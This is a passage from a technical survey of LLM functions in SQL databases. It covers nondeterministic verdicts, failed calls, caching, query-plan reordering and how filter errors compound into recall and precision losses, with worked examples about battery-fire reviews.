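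Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving engines, take 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per output token. Their own system, Detent, takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps most of the fast kernels and fixes in advance the few values through which the batch affects which kernel runs. Self-hosted models can therefore give repeatable answers with much less slowdown than before, as long as whoever runs them tunes the system to the expected traffic. One workload took over four times as long with settings meant for a different kind of traffic.

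Even the deterministic modes of some LLM servers are not always repeatable. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call a system deterministic if, for a fixed configuration, the same prompt and initial sampler state always give bit-for-bit identical scores for the next token at each position. They varied the batch, how the server splits up a long prompt, and its reuse of earlier computations. With Llama-3.1-8B, three of four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang passed every test. With Gemma3-4B, all four failed in every category. Their own engine, which comes with machine-checked proofs, passed all 5,488 comparisons but is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

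Deterministic kernels also guarantee the same output only within a single deployment. When Suzuki moved a fully deterministic pipeline to another type of GPU, 34 of 776 labels changed. Customers of hosted models usually can't choose the kernels, so most databases that call a commercial model can't rely on them.

### Several rows in one prompt

Each prompt repeats the instruction, so engines can save money by putting many rows into one prompt and asking for a list of verdicts. *Beyond Quacking* lists this among Flock's optimizations. The model reads all the rows in the prompt as one text, so any row can influence any verdict. The verdict on row t is then M((t, neighbours), ℓ) instead of M(t, ℓ). In server batching, each request keeps its own prompt, and the other requests affect only the rounding.

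Review r₃, with its smoking and melted battery, might look mild in a prompt with reviews about explosions and serious in one with complaints about late parcels. Small changes to the table can alter the neighbours of many rows. Suppose an engine packs 10,000 reviews in table order, ten to a prompt. If someone deletes the first review, every later review moves up one place and every prompt changes. Even deterministic inference can then return different answers, because the prompt x is different.

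Yasser, Dorbani and Mhedhbi (2026), in *Factorized and Vectorized Execution*, pack join results even more tightly. If one value goes with three values from a second column and three from a third, the nine joined rows contain 27 values, but a prompt can list the seven distinct ones and leave the model to combine them. They report that this cuts costs considerably while quality stays the same or sometimes improves. Individual verdicts can change even when average quality doesn't, as the GSM8K test showed. A direct test would have the model judge the same rows next to different neighbours and count how many verdicts change.

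BigQuery has a cheaper mode, still in preview, that can make rows depend on each other in another way. According to Google Cloud's *The AI.IF function*, this mode uses a small local model for most rows and needs about 3,000 input rows to train it. Because the training rows come from the query's own input, the answer for one review may depend on which other reviews the query covers.

### Calls that fail

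A failed call to BigQuery's AI.IF returns NULL, so a filter drops the row. If the call for r₂ fails in the retailer's query and the other verdicts stay the same, the query returns the two orders of r₁ and the five of r₃ but omits the 40 orders of r₂ without raising an error.

The opposite query also misses the orders of r₂. In SQL, NOT NULL evaluates to NULL, so a search for reviews that do not report a fire drops r₂ and returns only the 103 orders of r₄ and r₅. Together, the two queries return 110 of the 150 orders. If the call succeeds the next day, the first query returns 47 orders again, even though the data hasn't changed.

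The limit on the share of failed rows, an argument called `max_error_ratio`, is 1.0 by default, so BigQuery stops the query only if every single row fails. A limit of 0.1 would have stopped the retailer's query, since one failure in five is 20%. The cheaper mode with the local model doesn't support this argument. A safer approach is to store the verdicts first and count the missing ones:

```sql
CREATE TABLE Judged AS
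SELECT product, text,
       AI.IF(('This review reports a battery fire: ', text)) AS fire
FROM Reviews;

SELECT fire, COUNT(*) FROM Judged GROUP BY fire;
```

The last query returns a separate line for NULL. Such failures are common enough to matter. With reasoning turned off, GPT-6 Luna reached its output limit without a usable answer on 53 of Suzuki's 1,400 calls.

### What an optimizer may assume about a function

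Long before LLMs, databases had functions whose results can vary, such as those that return the current time or a random number. In PostgreSQL, a function's author can assign it one of three volatility classes, which determine how the optimizer may treat calls to it.

| Class | Promise | Example | What the optimizer may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immutable | The same arguments always give the same result | Converting text to lower case | Compute the result once, in advance, if the arguments are constants; use the function in an index |
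| Stable | The same arguments give the same result within one SQL statement | The time at which the transaction began | Replace several calls in a statement with one |
| Volatile | None | A random number | Assume nothing, and call the function again for every row |

An ordinary LLM call is volatile. With that label, the engine would have to make all 150 calls in the pull-up plan and could not safely move the filter elsewhere in the plan. If the author labels the function stable or immutable, the optimizer can save calls, but PostgreSQL doesn't check whether the results repeat. If the label is false, the optimizer can treat plans as equivalent even though their answers may differ.

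The SQL standard has a simpler distinction between deterministic and non-deterministic functions. EDB's *AI Functions Reach the SQL Standard* reports that the international committee behind the standard has discussed model inference and a proposal for a function called AI_GENERATE. EDB, which sells PostgreSQL products, does not mention determinism in its summary, so it is unclear whether the proposal addresses it. Classifying AI_GENERATE as deterministic would let engines merge repeated calls, while classifying it as non-deterministic would keep it out of table constraints under the standard's existing rules.

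### When the model changes under a stored result

Many companies store the result of a query and keep it up to date. Snowflake calls such a result a dynamic table. With incremental refresh, the engine processes only the rows that have changed since the last update, which saves a lot of money if each row requires an LLM call.

Volatile functions cause problems for incremental methods in general. Suppose an engine keeps a count of fire reviews and someone deletes r₃. The engine can re-evaluate the condition on r₃ and subtract one if the answer is yes. If the answer was yes at first but is now no, the count stays one too high.

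Snowflake bars volatile user-defined functions from incremental refresh but allows its own AI functions. In a release note of 11 September, Snowflake (2025) announced that these functions may appear in the SELECT clause of dynamic tables that refresh incrementally. Snowflake's *支持的动态表查询*, the Chinese edition of its page on queries that dynamic tables support, lists several of them under non-deterministic functions. Snowflake's AI_FILTER can therefore run in an incremental refresh, but a user's own Python function that calls an LLM cannot if it is correctly marked as volatile.

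After a change of model, the table contains verdicts from both models, because the new one judges only reviews that arrive later and old reviews that someone edits. Suppose 100 new reviews a month report a fire, and the old model recognises 60 of them and the new one 90. If neither raises false alarms, the monthly count rises by half when the model changes, and the retailer might wrongly conclude that the batteries have become more dangerous.

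Snowflake protects users from the same problem in ordinary code. If someone replaces an immutable user-defined function that an incrementally refreshed table uses, the next refresh fails. But when a provider updates a model under the same name, the database gets no such signal. The user could rebuild the whole table with the new model, but this needs a call for every row and changes past figures. Rebuilding would change some verdicts even if the model had stayed the same.

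Such updates happen without notice. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns of silent changes behind commercial services. Databricks' *ai_gen function* documentation says that the company may switch to another model if a better one emerges, and BigQuery picks a model for each AI.IF query unless the user names one. Naming the model, as Snowflake does in its example, prevents these switches but doesn't guarantee stable answers. In Suzuki's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same labels in all five runs on each day. Between the days, one label changed through one Google service and two changed through the other, although the model name stayed the same. Suzuki could not tell whether the model, the software or the hardware had changed.

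### Caching verdicts

An engine can store each verdict and reuse it when the same input comes up again:

```text
key    = hash(model name, instruction, text of the review)
value  = the model's verdict
```

In the pull-up plan, this reduces the 150 calls to five, because all 100 copies of r₄ share one entry. It also makes the filter pointwise-deterministic, meaning that as long as the engine keeps the entry, the verdict on an input depends only on that input and never varies. Reruns then return the same rows, and an order that arrives next week gets the same verdict as earlier orders for the same review.

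Caching doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. Suppose again that the model answers yes to r₄ in 30% of readings. Without a cache, the pull-up plan returns about 30 of the 100 orders, and the retailer warns some buyers of a dangerous product but not others. With a cache, the query reuses the first verdict for every order, so it returns all 100 orders with a probability of 30% and none otherwise. The average is 30 orders either way, but a wrong first verdict stays in the cache until someone deletes it.

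The choice of cache keys and stored values also affects the answers. If the key identifies the model only by name, the cache keeps returning old verdicts after a silent update, and these mix with new ones as they do in an incrementally refreshed table. If a prompt packs several reviews together but the key covers only one, the cache preserves a verdict that the other reviews in the original prompt may have influenced. If the engine caches NULL after a failed call, a brief outage removes the row from every later query. Two workers that read the same new review at the same time may also get different verdicts, so the engine must keep one and discard the other.

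Caching a deterministic model's answers only saves time and money, because the engine can recompute any entry it deletes. With a hosted model, the cached answer may be the only copy available. Suzuki notes that a stored output preserves the original result but can't show that the system would still produce it. Providers retire hosted models on a few months' notice, but European rules require makers of medical devices to keep their technical documentation for at least ten years.

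## When reordering a query plan changes its result

Databases had slow conditions long before LLMs. A condition can run a user's own program on every row, such as one that analyses a photograph, and this can take far longer than joining two tables. Joseph Hellerstein and Michael Stonebraker studied where a plan should place such conditions in *Predicate Migration* (1993). In *PLOP*, Mang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) also credit them with function caching, the idea behind today's caches of LLM verdicts.

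The cheapest order depends on what each condition costs per row and how many rows it removes. Suppose conditions A and B are independent, A costs 1 unit per row and keeps half the rows, and B costs 10 units and keeps a tenth. Running A first costs 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 units per row, and running B first costs 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 10.1. In general, the cheapest order for independent conditions starts with the one that has the largest (1 − s)/c, where s is the share of rows it keeps and c is its cost per row.

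The program gives the same result for the same photograph every time, so both orders return the same rows. Kim points out that with exact conditions of this kind "only cost is at stake". Optimizers for LLM operators have adopted this way of comparing plans, but the plans may not always return the same answer.

### Four levels of equivalence

Kim distinguishes four senses in which two plans for the same query can be equivalent. The examples come from the battery-fire query. Escalating a review means sending it to a stronger model. For the predictions here, Kim assumes the stronger model is always right.

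| Level | Two plans are equivalent if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | they return the same answer when every verdict is the true one | pushdown and pull-up, whatever policy the engine uses |
| Implementation | they return the same answer with the verdicts that the policy actually gives | pushdown and pull-up with the rule p ≥ 0.5, which both return 47 orders |
| Confidence-relative | the model's confidences predict the same recall and precision for both | two plans with a predicted recall of 0.95 and precision of 0.92, even if they return different orders |
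| Admissibility | both meet the user's target | for a target of 0.9 on both measures, escalating only r₄ or escalating both r₃ and r₄ |

Oracle equivalence follows from the ordinary rules of algebra, but it does not limit how bad an answer can be. A policy can accept, reject or escalate each of the five reviews, giving 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 486 with the two plans. All 486 are oracle-equivalent, including the ones that reject every review and return nothing. An optimizer that compared them by cost alone would choose one that rejects every review, because it escalates no reviews and joins no rows.

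Confidence-relative equivalence lets an optimizer predict such differences before it runs a plan. Starting from the rule p ≥ 0.5, escalating either r₃ or r₄ takes one call to the stronger model. Predicted recall is 0.58 if r₃ is escalated and 0.998 if r₄ is, because r₄ has 100 orders and r₃ has five. But these predictions are only as accurate as the confidences they use.

### When the plan cannot matter

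Kim proves that a pointwise-deterministic policy gives all classically equivalent plans the same answer. The argument is short:

1. The policy's verdict on a review depends only on its text, so one could write all the verdicts into a new column of the table.
2. Each plan then does the same as an ordinary query that compares this column with 1.
3. The rules for moving filters and joins hold for any column, whatever its values, so every plan returns the same rows.

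The verdicts don't need to be correct, since a model that always rejects r₄ loses the same 100 orders in every plan. The policy may also escalate to a stronger model, as long as that model's verdict is fixed too. The result covers queries made of filters, joins, projections and unions, so an optimizer can compare plans for these queries by cost alone.

According to Kim, the plan can affect the quality of the answer in only four ways:

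- **Thresholds fitted to the plan's own rows.** JEVDB, the engine built around a small decision model, has a mode that labels about 200 candidate rows with an LLM judge and sets its thresholds from them. A different plan produces different candidates.
- **Policies that use context.** An engine might escalate r₄ because it has 100 orders. That number depends on more than the review's text.
- **Approximate pruning.** An engine can use a cheap test to discard rows before the model sees them. If the test sometimes discards a true match, the answer depends on where the plan applies it. A test that discards only false rows is safe if the verdicts on the remaining rows stay the same.
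- **Nondeterminism in the model.** The same text may get a different verdict on the next call.

Putting several rows into one prompt also breaks the same condition, because the verdict on a review then depends on the other reviews in the prompt.

### A pushdown that lowers precision

Kim shows with a small example that fitted thresholds can make pushdown unsafe. The shop now has 100 reviews. Ninety are about niche products with one order each, and the model gives each of these reviews a confidence of 0.98. The other ten are about popular products with 100 orders each, and the model gives each of these a confidence of 0.80. The user wants the list of orders to have an expected recall and precision of at least 0.9.

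The engine accepts every row with a confidence of at least h and sends the rest to a judge that is always right. It picks the smallest h at which the accepted rows have an expected precision of at least 0.95. It never rejects a row without the judge, so recall is 1 in both plans.

In the pushdown plan, the engine fits h to the 100 reviews. Accepting all of them gives an expected precision of (90 × 0.98 + 10 × 0.80)/100 = 0.962. This is above 0.95, so the engine sets h to 0.80 and escalates nothing. But each wrong verdict on a popular review adds 100 wrong orders to the result. On average, 88.2 + 800 = 888.2 of the 1,090 orders in the result are correct, a precision of 0.815.

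In the pull-up plan, the engine fits h to the 1,090 joined rows. Accepting all of them would give a precision of 0.815, which is too low, so the engine raises h to 0.98 and escalates the 1,000 rows of popular products. The judge keeps the 800 correct ones. The result has 890 rows on average, of which 888.2 are correct, for a precision of 0.998.

| | Pushdown | Pull-up |
|---|---|---|
| Rows used to fit the threshold | 100 reviews | 1,090 joined rows |
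| Share of these from popular products | 10% | 92% |
| Threshold h | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Rows sent to the judge | 0 | 1,000 |
| Precision of the orders returned | 0.815 | 0.998 |

An engine can keep the cheaper pushdown plan if it weights each review by its number of orders when it sets the threshold. With the threshold of 0.98 taken from the joined rows, the pushdown plan would escalate ten reviews and reach the same precision of 0.998. At Kim's prices of 1 unit for the small model and 50 for the judge, this would cost 100 + 10 × 50 = 600 units. The pull-up plan costs 1,090 + 1,000 × 50 = 51,090 units if the engine doesn't reuse verdicts.

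Kim then simulated 200 databases with 2,000 reviews each, about a tenth of them on popular products with 50 to 400 orders. The target was again 0.9 for both recall and precision. The engine accepted rows with confidence above a band, rejected those below it and escalated those inside it. One version used a fixed band of 0.1 to 0.9, and the other fitted the band to a random sample of 200 of the plan's own rows.

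| Band | Plan | Mean recall | Mean precision | Databases that met the target | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Pushdown | 0.997 | 0.983 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Fixed | Pull-up | 0.997 | 0.983 | 100% | 88.22 |
| Fitted | Pushdown | 0.992 | 0.924 | 62% | 0.86 |
| Fitted | Pull-up | 0.950 | 0.977 | 96% | 71.40 |

With the fixed band, the two plans returned identical results on every database, as the theorem requires. With the fitted band, pull-up met the target on 96% of databases and pushdown on 62%. Pushdown missed the target on so many databases, despite an acceptable average precision of 0.924, because its precision varied widely between them. The fixed band did best and cost only about 16% more than the fitted pushdown plan, though a user wouldn't normally know in advance that it was wide enough.

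Pull-up with the fitted band cost about 70 times as much as pushdown with the fixed one. Most of that gap would disappear if the simulated engine cached its verdicts. The size of the quality difference also depends on Kim's choice of data. In an earlier version, reviews of popular products had confidences around 0.5, so the pushdown plan escalated them anyway, and the two plans met the target on 93% and 96% of databases. The effect appears only when reviews are uncertain, have many orders and still score high enough for the engine to accept them.

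### One verdict or a hundred

Nondeterminism can make the result depend on the plan even when the rule is fixed and there are no thresholds to fit. Suppose again that the model says yes to r₄ in 30% of independent calls. Pushdown and pull-up without a cache both return 30 of r₄'s 100 orders on average.

However, the number of orders in the result varies much more between runs with pushdown, which makes one call for all 100 orders, than with pull-up, which makes one call per order. The standard deviation is 100 × √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 46, for pushdown and √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6, for pull-up.

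| | Pushdown, one call | Pull-up, 100 fresh calls |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of orders returned | 30 | 30 |
| Typical result | 0 or 100 | 21 to 39 |
| Chance of returning no orders | 70% | practically 0 |
| Chance that the product appears in a list of distinct products | 30% | practically 100% |

The last row of the table describes a query that asks for the products with a reported fire and removes duplicates. With set semantics even the averages differ, because one yes among pull-up's 100 calls is enough to put the product on the list. Pull-up also raises more false alarms. If a harmless review gets a yes in 5% of calls and its product has 100 orders, pushdown lists the product 5% of the time, while pull-up lists it 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).

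### Where optimizers place LLM filters

Current optimizers mostly try to reduce LLM calls, and the order of operations can greatly change how many a query needs. Liskowski and colleagues give the example of a search for research papers from a certain period that discuss energy efficiency in databases and contain a figure with results on TPC-H, a standard database benchmark. A plan that runs both semantic filters before the join makes 110,000 LLM calls, while one that checks the dates before the text and examines images only after the join makes 330.

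Whether pushdown or pull-up is faster depends on how many rows the join returns. In the Snowflake team's tests on two tables of New York Times articles, pull-up was faster when the join returned fewer rows than the filtered table contained, and pushdown was faster when it returned more. Choosing the plan with the fewest expected LLM calls gave the best times throughout. This works only if the optimizer can estimate the size of the join, which is hard in queries with many joins. Snowflake's engine also measures the cost and selectivity of filters while a query runs and can change their order. Running an ordinary filter before a semantic one made a test query up to seven times as fast. These experiments measured only time, on the assumption that moving a filter doesn't change the answer.

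Function caching often favours pull-up. Mang and colleagues prove that if an engine judges each distinct text only once, moving a semantic filter up past ordinary filters and inner joins never increases the number of LLM calls, because these operators can remove or repeat texts but can't introduce new ones. In their example, a user wants books about AI with positive reviews of at least three stars. Pushdown needs 4,000 calls, one for each of 1,000 books and 3,000 reviews. If the join leaves 800 of the books and 2,500 of the reviews, pull-up needs 3,300. The proof excludes moving a filter past a LIMIT, because taking five rows and then filtering them can give a different result from filtering first, even with an exact condition.

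Pull-up can make the joins very slow because they have to process unfiltered tables. PLOP, which extends DuckDB, therefore searches for the placement that minimises

```text
C = C_LLM + α · C_rel

C_LLM   distinct rows that semantic operators process
C_rel   rows that ordinary operators process
α       weight of an ordinary row relative to an LLM call
```

On a query with six joins, pull-up hit the 3,000-second time limit. PLOP kept one of the two semantic filters lower in the plan and finished in 443 seconds. Over 30 queries with GPT-5-mini, PLOP was 1.5 times as fast as an engine with caching but no placement optimization, and LLM costs fell by a factor of 4.18.

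Mang and colleagues describe their rewrites as preserving the meaning of the query, but PLOP's answers had an average F1 of only 0.85 against the unoptimized engine's answers. Mang and colleagues attribute the gap to nondeterminism in the model. PLOP's cache design supports this explanation. PLOP stores one verdict per distinct prompt and clears the cache after each query. Within a query the policy is therefore pointwise-deterministic, and by Kim's theorem different placements should agree if they share the same cache. Scoring a second run of the unoptimized engine against the first would show how much the model varies on its own, but the paper includes no such comparison.

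Mang and colleagues also ran 14 shopping queries from SemBench, which come with human labels. The unoptimized engine scored 0.865, PLOP 0.840 and pure pull-up 0.796. They conclude that placement doesn't systematically lower quality. That is plausible for PLOP, but without repeated runs it is harder to tell for pure pull-up, which scored 0.069 lower than the unoptimized engine.

### Changing the order of filters

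Kumarasinghe, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *iPDB*, tested both orders of two neighbouring semantic filters in their DuckDB extension, one for negative reviews and one for products made by Intel. Checking the reviews first took 1,067 LLM calls and 25.6 seconds, while checking the vendor first took 350 calls and 9.6 seconds. The system predicts the cost of each filter from features such as prompt length, and on a test set it chose the faster order 76% of the time.

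*Larch* (2026) describes an optimizer that orders a query's conditions separately for each row. A single "no" settles a row if the conditions are linked by AND, as does a single "yes" if they are linked by OR. Larch learns from earlier verdicts which condition is likely to settle a row, and aims to minimize the expected number of tokens. *Compositional Online Learning for Semantic Data Processing Systems* (2026) applies a variant of Larch to Snowflake's semantic filter. This variant updates its estimates after every LLM verdict, which takes about 7 milliseconds and happens during the next call. According to that paper, the order affects the cost but "never the row's truth value".

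Swapping two LLM filters doesn't change the result if the verdict on each condition is fixed. If the model draws a fresh, independent verdict each time, two runs may disagree, but the order still doesn't change the odds. A row that passes one filter with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.3 passes both with probability 0.27 in either order. Order may change the result when a filter is fitted to the rows that reach it. For example, if an engine first keeps only reviews about batteries and then fits thresholds for a filter that finds reviews mentioning fire, it fits them to different reviews than it would in the opposite order.

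### Merging several LLM calls into one

An engine can also save calls by asking for several answers at once. In *SEMA*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two ways to do this with a system that is also an extension of DuckDB. It can merge two filters into one, so that "is valid" and "is positive" become "is valid and positive", and it can put several rows into one prompt. In tests on four queries, prompts with 16 rows consistently lowered quality. Merging operators improved quality on the three queries where the second step built on the first, and lowered it on the one whose two tasks were unrelated.

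Qi and colleagues state that semantic filters can change places only under restrictive conditions, such as judging rows independently and using temperature 0. They then run their models at temperature 0 and assume that reordering is harmless. That assumption is too strong on an ordinary server, where other requests can change the rounding. Their system does check riskier changes, though. It works in three phases:

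1. It runs each filter separately on 1/32 of the rows, to estimate how many rows each one keeps and how closely the verdicts of different filters agree.
2. It tries several plans on another 3/32 and compares them with a reference plan that neither merges filters nor puts rows together.
3. It discards plans whose agreement with the reference is below a limit, 0.80 in the experiments, and uses the best remaining plan for the other 28/32.

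On one query about cryptocurrencies, a plan with merged filters agreed with the step-by-step plan on all 84 test rows and took half the time. Two plans that put several rows in each prompt agreed with it on 94% and 92% of the rows. Overall, the system was two to four times as fast as LOTUS and two to ten times as fast as Palimpzest, with comparable quality.

The final result combines rows from all three phases, so the method that judges a review depends on when the engine reads it. Storing the same reviews in a different order on disk could change the query's answer. If the engine measures plain accuracy, the 0.80 limit also allows a plan that disagrees with the reference on up to a fifth of the sample.

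Kumarasinghe and colleagues tested prompts of up to 16 rows, and their system spreads long and short texts evenly across prompts. They found no difference in output quality when they turned off this balancing. However, moving a filter above a join changes which reviews reach the model and therefore which ones share a prompt, so individual verdicts could still change.

### Replacing an LLM operator

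The largest savings come from replacing an operator with a cheaper one that computes something slightly different. The table gives results from the developers' own tests, which used different models and quality measures, so the rows aren't comparable.

| Replacement | System | Saving | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model decides the clear rows and a large one the rest | Cortex AISQL | 2.9 times as fast | F1 fell from 0.812 to 0.777 |
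| Labelling instead of judging every pair in a join | Cortex AISQL | 15 to 70 times as fast | often better |
| Extracting a feature from each side and then running an ordinary join | iPDB | from 2,539 to 84 seconds on one query | fell from 0.759 to 0.657 |
| An ordinary SQL condition that removes rows before the LLM call | Sema | from 1,023 to 552 calls on one query | F1 fell from 0.61 to 0.47 |

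Snowflake's engine uses an LLM during compilation to choose whether to rewrite a join as a labelling task, based on the user's prompt, table and column names, some statistics and sample values. Because the inputs include information about the data, the choice may change when the table changes. Liskowski and colleagues call the rewritten query "equivalent", although it can return different pairs than the original join.

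iPDB's replacement for joins works best when the condition depends on a fact that the model can extract. To match processors with compatible motherboards, the LLM can extract the socket type of each part, and the database then compares the types exactly. On a second query, this cut the time from 141 to 23 seconds and quality barely changed, from 0.560 to 0.556. Kumarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and let users turn the method off. The system also turns it off when the query contains a LIMIT, because it can then stop after finding enough pairs. Adding LIMIT 100 to a query can therefore change how the engine decides which pairs match.

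Qi and colleagues' system looks for a SQL condition that follows from the English one. In their example, a valid review can't have the text "nan", a marker for missing data that fills about 42% of the column, so the database can remove these rows without an LLM call. This is safe as long as every row that satisfies the English condition also satisfies the SQL one. A second LLM prompt checks this, but the check can be wrong. F1 stayed the same on two of the four test queries, improved slightly on one and got much worse on the other, as the table shows.

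Snowflake's combination of a small and a large model is the closest to Kim's counterexample. The engine learns its confidence thresholds from batches of the query's own rows, so a different plan can lead to different thresholds. It also has a budget for calls to the large model and keeps the small model's verdict once the budget runs out. A plan that sends more rows to the filter may therefore leave more of them to the small model. Liskowski and colleagues tested this method and the placement of filters separately, so their results don't show whether combining them changes answers.

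### BigQuery's default mode

BigQuery's cheaper mode, `MINIMIZE_COST`, may have the same problem in a stronger form. It trains a small local model on the query's own rows, and that model decides most of them. According to Google Cloud, this mode is the default for AI.IF, and the alternative, `MAXIMIZE_QUALITY`, sends every row to the remote LLM. The local model needs about 3,000 rows and their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text. If the query doesn't supply embeddings and the table doesn't generate them automatically, the remote LLM judges every row even in the default mode.

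The plan determines which rows reach the function, so the answers could depend on it. This is an inference from how the mode works. Google Cloud's description of the function doesn't discuss query plans, and the work on these optimizers doesn't measure the effect.

Suppose the retailer has 100,000 reviews with embeddings, but only 2,000 of them are about products that someone ordered this morning. If BigQuery filters the reviews before the join, it trains the local model on reviews of all products, and this model judges most rows. If it joins first and each review matches one order, only 2,000 rows reach the function, too few for training, so the remote LLM would presumably judge them all. The two plans would then use different models to judge the same reviews.

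Adding an ordinary condition could have a similar effect. Adding `AND Reviews.stars <= 2` to a WHERE clause can normally only remove rows. But if BigQuery checks the stars first, it trains the local model only on negative reviews. The new model might accept r₃ when the old one rejected it, so the stricter query could return an order that the original left out.

Training the small model in advance would avoid this. *100x Cost & Latency Reduction* (2026) describes a prototype in BigQuery and AlloyDB, another Google database, that replaces LLM calls with small classification models trained online or offline. Once a model trained offline is fixed, its classification of a review no longer depends on the other rows in the query. The choice of plan then can't change the answer, provided that the engine also decides in advance which rows go to the small model and which to the LLM.

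## How wrong decisions spread through filters and joins

When an engine gives every text a fixed verdict, all plans for a query return the same rows, but some verdicts may still be wrong. The damage from a wrong verdict depends on how many output rows it affects and what the rest of the query does with those rows.

### Witnesses and contributions

Kim uses two terms to describe how errors spread. The witness of an output row is the set of model decisions used to derive it. In the battery-fire query, the witness of an order holds one decision, the verdict on the review that the join paired with that order. The contribution of a decision is the number of output rows that depend on it. With one semantic filter and a join, this is the join's fan-out, so the decision on r₄ has a contribution of 100.

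If the confidences are calibrated, accepting a review with confidence p is wrong with probability 1 − p, and rejecting it is wrong with probability p. Multiplying either probability by the review's fan-out gives the expected number of wrong orders.

| Review | Confidence p | Fan-out | Verdict | Chance of a mistake | Expected wrong orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0.98 | 2 | accept | 0.02 | 0.04 false |
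| r₂ | 0.90 | 40 | accept | 0.10 | 4.00 false |
| r₃ | 0.60 | 5 | accept | 0.40 | 2.00 false |
| r₄ | 0.30 | 100 | reject | 0.30 | 30.00 missing |
| r₅ | 0.05 | 3 | reject | 0.05 | 0.15 missing |

On average, the filter correctly accepts 0.98 + 0.90 + 0.60 = 2.48 fire reviews and misses 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35, so its expected recall over reviews is 2.48/2.83, or 0.88. Expected recall over orders is only 0.58, because the query returns 40.96 correct rows on average and misses 30.15. Review r₄ accounts for 30 of the 30.15 missing orders. Expected precision changes little, from 0.83 over reviews to 0.87 over orders.

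The figure of 0.58 is a ratio of two expected counts. The average recall over every combination of true labels is 0.78, because recall is close to 1 in the 70% of cases where r₄ does not report a fire and about 0.28 in the other 30%. Kim notes that the ratio approximates the average well when many decisions contribute to the output, but here two thirds of the orders depend on one review.

These predictions need no labelled data. In Kim's simulations, the predicted precision of a calibrated model was within about 0.01 of its real precision. When Kim made the model overconfident by pushing its confidences toward 0 and 1, predicted precision stayed at 0.98 while real precision fell to 0.87. The hidden errors were concentrated in reviews with many orders. Correcting the prediction with 100 labelled reviews, sampled in proportion to their fan-out, cut its typical error from 0.11 to 0.03.

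### A second condition

Suppose the retailer wants only customers who have complained about the same defect themselves. The query gets a second semantic filter, which reads the review and the notes on the order:

```sql
AND SEM((Reviews.text, Orders.notes), 'the customer reports the same defect')
```

This filter reads both tables, so it runs on joined rows, and every output row now has two decisions in its witness. Kim assumes that 20 of the 100 joined rows of r₄ get a confidence of 0.9 and the other 80 get 0.05, and that the filter again accepts rows with a confidence of at least 0.5. If r₄ reports a fire and the engine keeps it, the second filter passes 20 rows, of which 18 are correct on average. The contribution of r₄ falls from 100 to 18 correct rows, so rejecting it loses an expected 0.3 × 18 = 5.4 rows instead of 30.

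With several semantic operators, the contribution of a decision i is the expected number of correct rows that the engine returns if the answer to i is yes, minus the number if the answer is no:

```text
c(i) = Σ Π qⱼ

Σ    over the output rows whose witness contains i
Π    over the other decisions j in that witness
qⱼ   probability that decision j rightly lets the row through:
     pⱼ if the engine accepts, 0 if it rejects
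```

For r₄ the sum is 20 × 0.9 + 80 × 0 = 18. If r₄ reports a fire, four of the 80 rejected rows are true on average, but the second filter discards them whatever the engine decides about r₄.

The first decision also affects the contributions of the later ones. If the engine accepts r₄, each of the 20 accepted joined rows has a contribution of 0.3, the chance that r₄ really reports a fire. If it rejects r₄, all 100 decisions on the joined rows have a contribution of zero, so making them wastes 100 model calls.

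When a row needs two yes decisions, one wrong no loses it, and a second wrong no on the same row loses nothing more. Adding up the rows lost to each decision can therefore overcount the total.

### Why recall multiplies

A true output row reaches the answer only if the engine accepts every decision in its witness. Suppose operator j accepts each row that it should accept with probability Rⱼ, independently of the other operators. Every true row then survives the whole query with probability R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₖ, which is therefore also the expected recall. Two filters with a recall of 0.95 each give an expected recall of 0.9025, and five give 0.77. For two filters with equal recall to reach 0.95 together, each needs a recall of about 0.975.

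When a filter or join wrongly drops a row, later operators cannot recover it, however accurate they are, because they build their output only from the rows they receive. A later condition may still remove a row that was wrongly kept.

Multiplying the filters' recalls gives a reliable estimate of their combined recall only if their errors are independent. If 100 reviews satisfy two conditions and each filter misses five of them, combined recall is 0.95 when both miss the same five and 0.90 when they miss different ones. The range is this narrow because both filters were scored on reviews that satisfy both conditions. Scoring each filter on all the rows that satisfy its own condition can be much more misleading. *The Stretto Execution Engine for Semantic Data Systems* (Sanmartino, Urban et al., 2026) gives the example of one filter for medical images with signs of pneumonia and another for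 signs of lung cancer. Suppose 1,000 images show pneumonia and 50 of those also show cancer. A pneumonia filter that finds 950 of the 1,000 has a recall of 0.95, but if tumours make pneumonia harder to recognise, the 50 images it misses could be the ones the query asks for.

LLM verdicts on related conditions can also contradict each other. In *SemReuse*, Tran-Truong, Kieu and colleagues (2027) wrote 47 filters of the kind an analyst might run and listed 24 cases in which one condition should imply another, such as a document about medicine also being about science. They ran the filters on 2,000 documents with Llama-3.1-8B. The only implication that held exactly was between two identical conditions. In the median case, 9.3% of the documents that passed the narrower condition failed the broader one. For medicine and science, the share was 34%, and 62% to 66% with two larger open models.

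An analyst who filters for science first and medicine second would therefore lose at least a third of the documents that the medicine filter returns alone. Some of these losses may come from reasonable verdicts, since a patient's question about a prescription is about medicine but hardly about science. The models were also small, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, and stronger ones may be more consistent. Tran-Truong and colleagues warn that the recall guarantees their system gives for single filters cannot be multiplied to get a guarantee for a chain of filters.

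### Why precision does not

The number of false rows an operator adds to the final answer depends on the other operators in the query. Kim shows that accepting review i instead of rejecting it adds (1 − pᵢ) × d expected false rows, where d is the number of its joined rows that all the other filters would accept if the review did not meet this filter's condition. Review r₃ has five orders and a 40% chance of not reporting a fire. If the second filter accepted all five orders in that case, accepting r₃ would add two false rows on average. If it rejected all five, accepting r₃ would not lower precision.

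The same first filter can therefore lead to different results. Suppose it passes 200 reviews, only 100 of them correctly, and the second filter keeps all 100 correct ones. If the second filter independently removes nine tenths of the wrongly passed reviews, the final precision is 100/110, or 0.91. If those reviews all concern other defects that the second filter recognises and rejects, the precision is 1. If the same misleading phrases lead both filters to accept them, it stays at 0.5.

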